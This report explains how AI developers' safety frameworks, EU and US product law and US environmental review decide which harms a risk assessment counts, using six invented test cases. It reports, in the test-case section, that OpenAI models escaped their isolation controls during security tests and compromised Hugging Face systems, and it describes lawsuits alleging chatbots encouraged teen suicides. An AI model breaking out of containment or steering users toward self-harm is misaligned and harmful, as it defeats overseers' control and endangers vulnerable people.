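# Which Harms AI Developers Must Count in Their Risk Assessments

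## What it means for a risk assessment to count a harm

A risk assessment is a structured study of the harm that a product, project or system might cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is low enough to accept. Engineers write them for aircraft and medical devices. The companies that build the most capable AI models now write them too, partly by choice and partly because laws require it. No assessment covers every harm, so legislators, standards bodies or the companies themselves decide which ones to include. Their choices differ considerably between, for example, product safety law and an AI company's own safety policy.

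A counted harm is one that a rule or framework requires the assessor to identify and weigh. The boundary is the set of tests that separates counted harms from other harms. A harm outside the boundary is an exclusion, either because a rule names it as out of scope or because no rule or framework mentions it.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety, where the usual reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a live wire or a pathogen. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether anything sets it off, and whether they can avoid or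 limit the harm. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which lists the law's definitions, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

Corporate risk managers use the word "risk" differently. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the current ISO vocabulary unchanged, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. A lawsuit or a fire in a data centre is a risk in this sense. An injury to a stranger is a risk only if the company has an objective of avoiding such injuries, or if the injury leads to a fine or a lost customer. Many companies do have such objectives, and the vocabulary allows for health, safety and environmental ones but doesn't require them. It also notes that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another.

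A risk assessment that uses the corporate definition can leave out what economists call externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and get no compensation. For example, a factory saves money by skipping its water treatment, and people in the village downstream get sick. The factory's assessor could leave out the illness in good faith under the corporate definition, although it is plainly a harm under the product-safety definition.

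The scope clause of a draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (iTeh Standards, May 2026), excludes managing the risks that organisations themselves face. AI companies are less clear. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared international standards with the published frontier safety frameworks of five companies, which set out how each company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It found that the companies tend to leave their definition of risk implicit.

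### Developers and deployers

A developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available. A deployer is the organisation that uses the model or a product built on it, such as an employer or a hospital. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then releases it under its own name. The terms' meanings vary between documents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on cybersecurity, uses "deployers" to mean organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users. An employer that buys a screening tool for its own personnel office is a deployer under the Act, but arguably not as OpenAI uses the word.

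Who writes the assessment matters because the developer knows what the model can do, while the deployer knows whom it will be used on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many consequential harms appear only after others have built it into applications and deployed it at scale. Some firms, including Microsoft and Google, are both developers and deployers. There is no standard method for dividing responsibilities along the supply chain when setting an assessment's scope. Both parties can therefore leave out a harm if the developer attributes it to how the model is used and the deployer attributes it to the model itself.

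In older industries, ISO/IEC let a standards committee assess specific, known hazards on behalf of everyone who makes the product, or leave manufacturers to assess the hazards they find themselves. The committee approach is hard to use for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that such systems are safe, it is still unclear which hazardous events an assessor should identify.

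### What follows for a counted harm

In the ISO/IEC guide, the assessor first identifies who will use the product, who else it will affect, and how people will use it, including foreseeable misuse. The assessor then lists the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal and estimates the risk from each hazard. If a risk is above the tolerable level, the manufacturer reduces it and the assessor estimates it again, and they repeat this until the risk is tolerable. The manufacturer tries redesign first, then guards, then warnings, because guards can fail and users can skip instructions.

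Somebody has to set the tolerable level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give two examples from mature industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which particular safeguards are required. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't quantify how likely the harm is, so it is harder to tell whether the safeguards are proportionate.

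OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the whole process at one company. For each category of risk it tracks, OpenAI writes a threat model (an account of how the harm could happen) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. It tests models before deployment and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. A second report covers how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and for major deployments OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results and its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

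Standards and companies identify harms differently. Standards give assessors a procedure for finding risks but no list of them, as Ziosi and colleagues observe in their 2025 comparison. Companies tend to assess risks from a list, typically biological and other weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. A search can turn up a harm that nobody expected, while a company that starts from a list has largely decided which harms to count before the assessor begins.

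### The tests that draw a boundary

Six tests for whether a harm counts recur across laws, standards and company policies: what kind of harm it is, how large it is, how directly it is caused, who is affected, whether it is new, and whether anyone can measure it.

Small changes in the wording of a definition make a large difference to which kinds of harm count. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in an international technical dictionary, keeps the definition from the 1999 edition of the ISO/IEC guide, which included "physical injury". The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". The iTeh Standards draft changes the definition again for AI. It adds interference with fundamental rights and removes damage to property and the environment, which now counts only when it can lead to injury, ill health or an interference with someone's rights. Reading a person's private data without consent counts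 as an interference even if the person loses nothing by it.

A severity threshold is the minimum size of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, at which a harm counts. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and adds that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites another definition from the field, which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, and notes that safety engineering in general has been widening the range of harms it considers. A threshold also needs a rule for which losses to add together. Under a single-incident rule, only losses from the same event are added together, so moderate losses from separate events never reach the threshold, however large their total.

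Closeness of cause concerns the steps between the model and the harm, and who decides to take them. The EU AI Act defines an incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious damage or a breach of rights law. OpenAI requires an identifiable causal pathway. It also requires that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible remedy exists, so it doesn't count slow harms that someone could still repair.

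An assessor might consider only the effects on users, or also those on bystanders or whole communities. Ziosi and colleagues mention an engineering standard, IEEE 7010-2020, whose worked example for self-driving vehicles lists pedestrians, taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. An assessor who uses that list will find harms that someone thinking only about crashes will miss.

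Novelty is a criterion more specific to AI. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with tools other than frontier AI. It gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. Marginal risk is a related idea: the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or rival models already make possible. Established rules in other fields are similar, such as the European transport rule that a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, total risk can keep growing even though each model adds only a little.

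Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on the assessor's instruments as much as on the harm. OpenAI requires that capability tests can closely track the potential for harm. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta's criteria do not include measurability but are otherwise almost the same as OpenAI's, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

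Which harms count also depends on how a regime combines its tests. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, so a harm that fails any one of these tests is excluded. A rule that required a harm to pass only one of them would count far more harms.

### Left out, accepted, or given to someone else

Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. If the assessor's rules cover only disasters that kill thousands, this harm is not counted, so nobody records it or estimates how often it happens. If the rules do cover it and testing finds one dangerous answer in ten million, the assessor may count the harm but accept the risk as tolerable. Or the developer may agree with hospitals that a pharmacist will check every dose, which moves responsibility for the harm to the hospitals.

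Accepting a risk is different from excluding it, though people often call both "out of scope". In the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, accepting a risk is an informed decision, and the organisation must keep monitoring and reviewing the risks it accepts. An accepted risk, unlike an excluded one, therefore has an estimate on file and an occasion for review.

Moving a risk to another party, which the same vocabulary calls risk sharing, means distributing it by agreement, for example through a contract or insurance. A developer that writes in its own policy that discrimination is a matter for employers has not shared that risk, because no employer has agreed to take it on. A transfer also does not make anyone safer by itself; in the example, the pharmacist's check does that. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues leave both acceptance and transfer out of what they call mitigation.

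The term "residual risk" adds to the confusion. It means the risk that remains after safeguards, which can include risks that nobody identified. A company that reports little remaining risk may be right about every harm it looked for and still have missed others.

Companies could clear up much of this by giving reasons for what they leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for justifying its exclusions. The company had published four criteria for including a risk but had not explained which of them ruled out AI research and development, nuclear and radiological risks, persuasion or loss of control. OpenAI did better when it recorded that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that it would rely on usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Persuasion is still excluded from OpenAI's framework, so the framework's thresholds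 and reports do not apply to it.

### Six test cases

The cases below are invented. Their facts stay fixed from one regime to the next, so any difference in treatment comes from the rules.

1. Weapon: one user makes a pathogen with a model's help, and 200 people die.
2. Intrusion: an unsupervised agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, attacks three hospital groups in separate incidents and causes $400 million of damage each time.
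3. Suicides: 60 users die by suicide over a year after long conversations with a chatbot.
4. Hiring: employers' screening tools unlawfully reject 40,000 older applicants.
5. Layoffs: 30,000 support workers lose their jobs as 200 employers adopt a model, and they lose $1.89 billion in earnings, or about $63,000 each.
6. Opinion: many small persuasive effects shift votes and injure nobody.

The intrusion resembles a real incident. OpenAI has reported that during internal security tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

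The weapon causes the most deaths, followed by the suicides. The layoffs cost the most money, more than the intrusions, which cost $1.2 billion in total but never more than $400 million at a time. The cases also differ in who acts last before the harm. A user makes the pathogen, but the agent attacks the hospitals without anyone directing it. Employers reject the applicants and lay off the support workers, using a model that another company built. In the opinion case, the voters act last, and no individual voter could show that a model had changed their vote.

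## Product law counts by kind of injury

Product law has two branches. Safety law sets out what manufacturers must do before and during sale, and a public authority enforces it. Liability law lets people sue for compensation after a product harms them. In both branches, whether a harm counts depends first on its kind and then on its size, so one broken arm counts, but the lost earnings of thousands of uninjured people usually don't.

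Only safety law can require a risk assessment. Liability law works indirectly, by giving manufacturers much more reason to look for the kinds of harm they may have to pay for than for other kinds.

### What the safety statutes protect

The main consumer safety statutes in the EU and the US are narrower than the ISO/IEC guide, which also covers damage to property and the environment. The EU's statute, the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since 13 December 2024, and its current text is in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation defines a safe product as one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk or only minimal risks, consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. A phone whose battery catches fire doesn't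 meet that definition, but one that wipes its owner's photos probably does, because nobody's health or safety is at stake.

The regulation requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis before they sell a product and to report accidents that kill someone or seriously damage health. EdLaw's *The general safety requirement and its assessment* reproduces the criteria for judging safety. Two that suit AI products well are protection against malicious third parties, where their interference could affect safety, and the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, also cite the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being. The maker of a talking toy should therefore consider the toy's possible effects on a child's mental health as well as the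 risk of choking.

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 protects the public against "unreasonable risks of injury". It defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so property damage and financial loss don't count. In *Forester v. CPSC* (1977), a dispute over safety rules for bicycles, a federal appeals court read "unreasonable" to require weighing the severity and likelihood of the injury against the burden a rule places on manufacturers and consumers. This weighing therefore covers only the kinds of injury in the Act's definition.

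The Consumer Product Safety Act doesn't generally require manufacturers to write a risk assessment before sale, but they must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if they learn that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Act covers consumer "articles", and it is unsettled whether that includes a chatbot that comes without a physical device.

### The closed list in the EU's new directive

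Lawyers call a category of loss for which a court can award compensation a head of damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, has a short and closed list of them. In the text published by the Council of the EU, people have a right to compensation for only these types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
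- damage to property
- destruction or corruption of data

The directive treats software as a product and an AI developer as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Psychological harm counts only if a medical professional certifies it, it affects the victim's general state of health, and it could require therapy or treatment. Distress after an unpleasant conversation with a chatbot would not qualify, but a diagnosed depressive illness might.

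Property damage excludes the defective product itself and anything its owner uses exclusively for work. The rule for data is stricter and excludes files used for work even if they are also used privately. Suppose a faulty program destroys a freelancer's laptop. She can claim for the laptop if she also uses it at home, but not for the client accounts stored on it. She also can't claim for family photos that she can recover for free, such as from a backup.

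When one of the listed harms occurs, compensation covers all resulting material losses, including lost income. National law determines whether it also covers pain and suffering. Lost income alone is a pure economic loss, a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. The recitals cite pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as examples of damage that "should not by themselves trigger liability". They also distinguish destroying data from leaking it, so a hospital patient whose records appear online has no claim under this directive for the leak itself.

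Victims of these other harms can still sue under other laws, such as data protection law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back.

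The new rules set no severity threshold. Under the old law, claimants bore the first €500 of property damage, but the new rules drop this deduction (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). National law also cannot cap a manufacturer's total liability.

Even a covered kind of harm leads to compensation only if the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable misuse, such as misuse by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every possible side effect. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

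One defence resembles the measurability test that AI companies use. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a developer could not rely on this defence merely because its own tests missed a fault that published research had made discoverable. Some countries don't allow the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states.

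### When the directive applies

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The original text applied it to products placed on the market after that date, but a correction changed this to products marketed after 8 December, as Reed Smith reports. A summary on the European Parliament's legislative file, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the original wording. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 law. But the recitals describe a substantially modified product as essentially new, so a model released in November 2026 might come under the new rules after major retraining, though probably not after a routine update.

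Many countries are late in enacting the directive. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. In Germany, Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a vote in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the Bundestag passed the law that week. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a state enacts it, so people in late countries may have to rely on the older national rules for a while.

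### Why US courts exclude pure economic loss

US product liability law comes mostly from state courts, which exclude many purely financial losses under the economic loss rule. The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), a maritime decision that many state courts have followed. Four oil supertankers had faulty turbines. A badly designed part wore away on three of them, and a valve was installed backwards on the fourth. The faults injured nobody and damaged only the turbines. The companies that had chartered the ships sued the manufacturer for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income.

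They sued in tort, the part of law that deals with civil wrongs outside contract. One of the ships had sailed through a severe storm without full power, and some of the appeals judges would have allowed a claim for that near miss. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected all the claims. It held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself.

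The Court reasoned that an injury can overwhelm a person who is unprepared for it, whereas a business can insure itself against a broken turbine. A business can also negotiate, paying more for a generous warranty or accepting a limited one at a lower price, and the Court saw no reason to rewrite such a deal afterwards. The Court also wrote that tort law would overwhelm contract law if it covered every disappointing purchase.

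The Court also worried that liability would have no end. If the charterers could recover their lost income, the companies that subchartered the ships could claim for the delay, as could the charterers' customers, and so on. Courts often limit liability to losses that a defendant could foresee, but a manufacturer can foresee all of these. The worry is greater for a general-purpose AI model than for a turbine, because an hour's failure of a widely used model could delay work at thousands of companies, each with customers of its own.

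Some courts had already rejected this reasoning. They found it arbitrary that a claimant could recover lost profits if a product also caused a physical injury, but not if it only broke down. They argued that the same defect causes both losses, and that a manufacturer can predict and insure against product failures. The Supreme Court accepted that these were "legitimate questions" but thought the need for a limit more important. Geistfeld argues in *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law* that *East River* was an error that endangers consumers. The Court's argument from bargaining is weaker for consumers, who rarely negotiate the terms when they buy a car or a chatbot subscription.

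The bargaining argument fails for people who weren't part of the sale. A support worker who loses her job because her employer adopted a model never bought anything from the developer and had no chance to ask for a warranty. The remaining reasons for denying her compensation are the fear of unlimited liability and the older principle that tort law doesn't compensate workers or businesses for losing out to lawful competition.

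Even in ordinary cases, it can be hard to tell where the product ends and other property begins. In *Saratoga v. Martinac* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a fishing boat that caught fire and sank because of a defective hydraulic system. It held that the owner could recover for the nets, spare parts and extra skiff that the first owner had added, because these were not part of the original product. Software is harder, because if a coding agent ruins a company's database, a court has to decide whether the database is separate from the product and whether data is property at all.

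### The chatbot death cases

Recent lawsuits have tested whether product liability covers harm from conversations with chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She also sued the company's founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long exchanges with one of the app's characters. Fortune (2026) reported that the claims in her case and similar ones included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

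The defendants argued that the app was not a product, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claim for defective design. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, she rejected the defendants' categorical argument about software. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supported the case, welcomed the ruling, which let nearly all the claims proceed.

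No jury decided whether the design was defective. Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. The judge then dismissed the suit, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026). The 2025 decision is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage, which other courts can follow but don't have to.

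Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had designed it to foster dependence. Their claims included wrongful death, as well as defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed misuse. By then, no judge in the case had ruled on whether ChatGPT was a product. The status of *Raine* in late 2026 is less clear than that of *Garcia*.

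Both cases are about a death, which product law has always counted as an injury, so neither depends on whether psychological harm counts. The new claim is that a conversation can result from a product's design and cause a death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another such suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced her anti-seizure medication.

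In the US, claims for psychological harm are harder to win when there was no death or bodily injury. Many states compensate emotional distress only in limited circumstances, such as when the claimant also suffered a physical impact or was in physical danger. Some of the newer suits will test those limits. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old and mental health harms. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Some developers have also begun testing models for mental health harms, and some researchers want AI safety work to cover psychological harm more generally.

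### A bill with a wider definition of harm

US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such in federal law. It would let individuals and government lawyers sue developers over defective design, missing warnings and broken express warranties.

The bill's definition of harm includes physical injury, death and property damage. It also includes mental anguish and emotional distress, financial and reputational injury, and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. This is much wider than the EU's list. Emotional distress could count without a medical certificate. Financial loss could count without injury or property damage, which would remove much of the economic loss rule for AI products.

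A claimant would still have to connect the loss to a fault in the product or in the developer's conduct. If a design fault led an AI system to give someone ruinous investment advice, the money lost could count. If a model did a worker's job well and cheaply, her lost wages probably would not count, even though they are a financial injury in the ordinary sense.

### The six cases under product law

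The table shows only whether the law recognises each kind of harm. A claimant would also have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm.

| Case | Consumer safety statutes | EU liability directive | US product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Intrusion | Doesn't count without a risk to health | Doesn't count | Physical damage counts; data and lost income are uncertain |
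| Suicides | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Hiring | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Layoffs | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Opinion | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The 200 deaths in the weapon case are clearly a kind of harm that product law counts, but the difficulty is that a user caused them deliberately. Making a pathogen differs greatly from the EU directive's examples of foreseeable misuse, which involve inattentive operators and children. But once a product is defective, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability under the directive. The families could argue that a model that helps make such a weapon is defective because it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. In the US, another person's crime often breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. A developer that tests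 its models for this risk would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

Even one suicide counts, so the 60 don't need to be added together. Each family has its own claim but must show that the chatbot's design contributed to that particular death. In the US, developers can argue that suicide was the user's own independent act, so plaintiffs focus heavily on what the company could foresee.

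The EU directive doesn't cover the intrusions, regardless of the $1.2 billion total, because it compensates only natural persons and hospital groups are organisations. It also excludes data used for work and property used exclusively for work. A patient injured because doctors couldn't open her records might have a claim, but the invented case includes no such injury. US law allows organisations to sue over damage to their property, so the hospitals could claim for ruined equipment. Whether corrupted data counts as property is unsettled, and the hospitals would have to resolve that question before they could recover the income they lost with it.

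The 40,000 older applicants suffered discrimination, which the EU directive leaves to other laws. If one of them developed a certified depressive illness after repeated rejections, she could claim for personal injury, but she would have to prove that a defect in the screening tool caused the illness. The other applicants would need to rely on employment law.

The 30,000 support workers have no claim for their $1.89 billion in lost earnings because they suffered neither injury nor property damage. If a defective office chair had injured one of them and she had lost the same $63,000 while recovering, the EU directive would cover her lost income.

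Changing votes causes none of the listed harms. To claim for persuasion under the AI LEAD Act's clause on distorted behaviour, a voter would have to show that a model had changed her own behaviour, which none of the voters in this case could do.

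## Environmental review counts by closeness of cause

In an environmental review, public authorities study the likely effects of a dam, mine or railway before they approve it. Whether an effect counts depends more on how closely the project causes it than on the kind of injury, which is where product law starts. A death can be left out if too many other people's decisions lie between it and the project. Courts have spent more than 50 years deciding how far along a chain of consequences an assessor has to look.

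### How a federal review works

The US National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, became law on 1 January 1970. It imposes duties on federal agencies and also affects private builders who need federal money or permission. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), a rule from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises on the Act, sets out the current steps.

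A review begins with a proposed action, such as an application to build a railway. The agency decides how much study the action needs. It can exclude categories of action that normally have no significant environmental effect. If it doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full environmental impact statement.

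The statement covers the feasible alternatives and the project's effects, including any harm the builder can't avoid. The agency usually publishes a draft, collects comments and then publishes a final version. Since 2023, the law has normally limited a statement to 150 pages and two years of work.

NEPA doesn't control what the agency then decides. An agency can find that a railway will damage a wetland and approve the railway anyway, unless another law forbids that. It must study and disclose the harms that count under NEPA, but NEPA gives it no duty to reduce them. Opponents can still sue over a gap in the statement, and courts have cancelled approvals on that ground, so builders and campaigners fight hard over which effects the statement must cover.

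### Fear of a reactor

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other was offline for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to keep it shut down until the Commission could determine whether it was safe. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and weaken the surrounding communities. It said people were already suffering from anxiety, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. The Commission declined to take evidence on these harms, but a federal appeals court ruled that it had to consider them.

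The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). All parties agreed that NEPA covers effects on health and that health can include psychological health. The residents thought this was enough, but the Court held that there must also be a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the harm. It compared this requirement to proximate cause, the tort doctrine that limits liability to consequences sufficiently close to the wrongful act.

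Restarting the reactor would release low-level radiation and warm water, and the Commission had studied both. But the residents' distress came from the risk of another accident. The Court reasoned that a risk is by definition something that hasn't happened in the physical world, and that it distresses people only once they perceive it. The risk and the perception were two extra links that made the causal chain from the restart to the distress too long.

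The severity of the harm made no difference. The Court imagined strict new federal rules that forced hospitals to close, causing many patients to die. NEPA wouldn't require a study of those deaths, because they wouldn't result from a change in the physical environment.

Under the decision, an assessor still has to consider a possible meltdown, but not people's dread of one. The Court stressed that the effects of an actual accident were "an entirely different case", and the Commission had studied several possible accidents. Justice Brennan added that psychological injury could still count if it came from the direct sensory impact of a physical change, which would presumably include the noise of a new airport.

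Some of the Court's reasons were practical. Agencies would have had to develop psychiatric expertise that they didn't otherwise need, and they would have struggled to separate illness caused by fear from opposition to a policy. Dougherty (1983), who argued in the *Environmental Law Reporter* that NEPA gives health the highest priority, accepted the result but thought the opinion left several questions unresolved.

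### Effects an agency can't prevent

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court added a limit based on an agency's powers. Since 1982, the US had refused to let new Mexican trucking companies operate in the country. An international panel ruled in 2001 that this broke a trade agreement, and the President said he would lift the ban once new safety rules were ready. Congress then barred the truck safety agency from processing applications until it had issued such rules, so no new Mexican truck could enter the interior before then.

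The agency's environmental assessment covered the fumes, noise and danger from extra roadside inspections. It left out the exhaust from the trucks themselves and found no significant impact. The challengers argued that the rules would let the trucks in and that anyone could foresee the exhaust.

The Court unanimously sided with the agency, which couldn't overrule the President and had to register any company that met the safety and financial requirements. It held that an agency with no power to prevent an effect isn't its legal cause, even if the effect wouldn't have happened without the agency's action. A study of the exhaust would have been useless, because the agency couldn't have acted on the findings or on the public's comments.

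Sachs (2004), in *The Supreme Court Decision To Let Mexican Trucks Roll*, objected that the agency did play a key causal role. The ruling also meant that nobody had to study the exhaust, because the President could have kept the trucks out, but NEPA applies to agencies and not to the President.

Another part of the judgment shows that cause and control are separate tests. The federal air quality rules in the case defined "caused by" to include any emissions that wouldn't occur without the agency's action. The exhaust arguably met that definition. But the rules counted emissions that happen later or elsewhere only if the agency also had practical control over them, and it had no such control over the exhaust.

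### Oil wells and refineries along a railway

The Uinta Basin in Utah is rich in oil, which currently leaves by truck over narrow mountain roads. A group of seven counties applied to build an 88-mile railway connecting the basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. It covered the line's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air quality in detail.

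The Board gave less attention to the extra drilling the railway would encourage in the basin (upstream effects) and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast (downstream effects). It estimated that the additional oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The upper figure is about Sweden's share. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023 because the Board hadn't analysed the drilling and refining fully enough.

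All eight justices who took part in the Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) voted to reverse. They split five to three on the reasons (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025).

Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion holds that a separate project breaks the chain of causation, even if it is foreseeable. If a new highway might lead someone to build houses nearby, the highway's assessor doesn't have to study the houses. The wells and refineries were separate because third parties would develop them and other agencies would regulate them. Pollution from the project itself can still count if it flows down a river or drifts downwind, because distance alone doesn't break the chain. Corporate carbon accounting is often broader and can include emissions from a company's suppliers and customers.

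The majority also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where to stop tracing a project's effects. Even if an environmental impact statement is inadequate, a court needn't cancel the approval unless more study might have changed the agency's decision. The majority blamed earlier courts for delays that made railways, wind farms and housing more expensive. This argument is about the delay and expense of a wide boundary and has little to do with how causation works.

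Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, relied only on the Board's lack of power. Railways must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so in her view the Board couldn't reject a line because of what customers would do with the oil. One Board member, however, had thought the Board could weigh the harms of oil development, particularly as the railway's "entire purpose" was to encourage that development. Sotomayor added that the more authority an agency has to prevent a harm, the greater its duty to consider it.

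Federal guidance has since followed the majority. Under non-binding guidance from September 2025, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

### When economic harm counts

Under the federal regulations of 1978, economic or social effects didn't by themselves require an environmental impact statement. Closing a federal office and dismissing the staff didn't require one on account of the lost jobs, because losing a job isn't a change in the physical environment. But if an agency was already writing a statement, and the economic effects were connected to physical ones, it had to discuss both. For example, a statement on a new dam had to cover the livelihoods of the farmers whose land it would flood.

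Those regulations are no longer in force. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order directing the Council to write the regulations. The Council removed them that spring and made the removal final on 8 January 2026, with no changes in response to about 108,000 comments, mostly form letters. Agencies now work mainly from their own procedures, according to JD Supra's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*.

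Economic loss alone still shouldn't trigger a statement, because the Court in *Metropolitan Edison* based the need for a physical link on the Act itself. The duty to discuss economic effects alongside physical ones is less secure because it came from the regulations, and it now depends largely on each agency's procedures.

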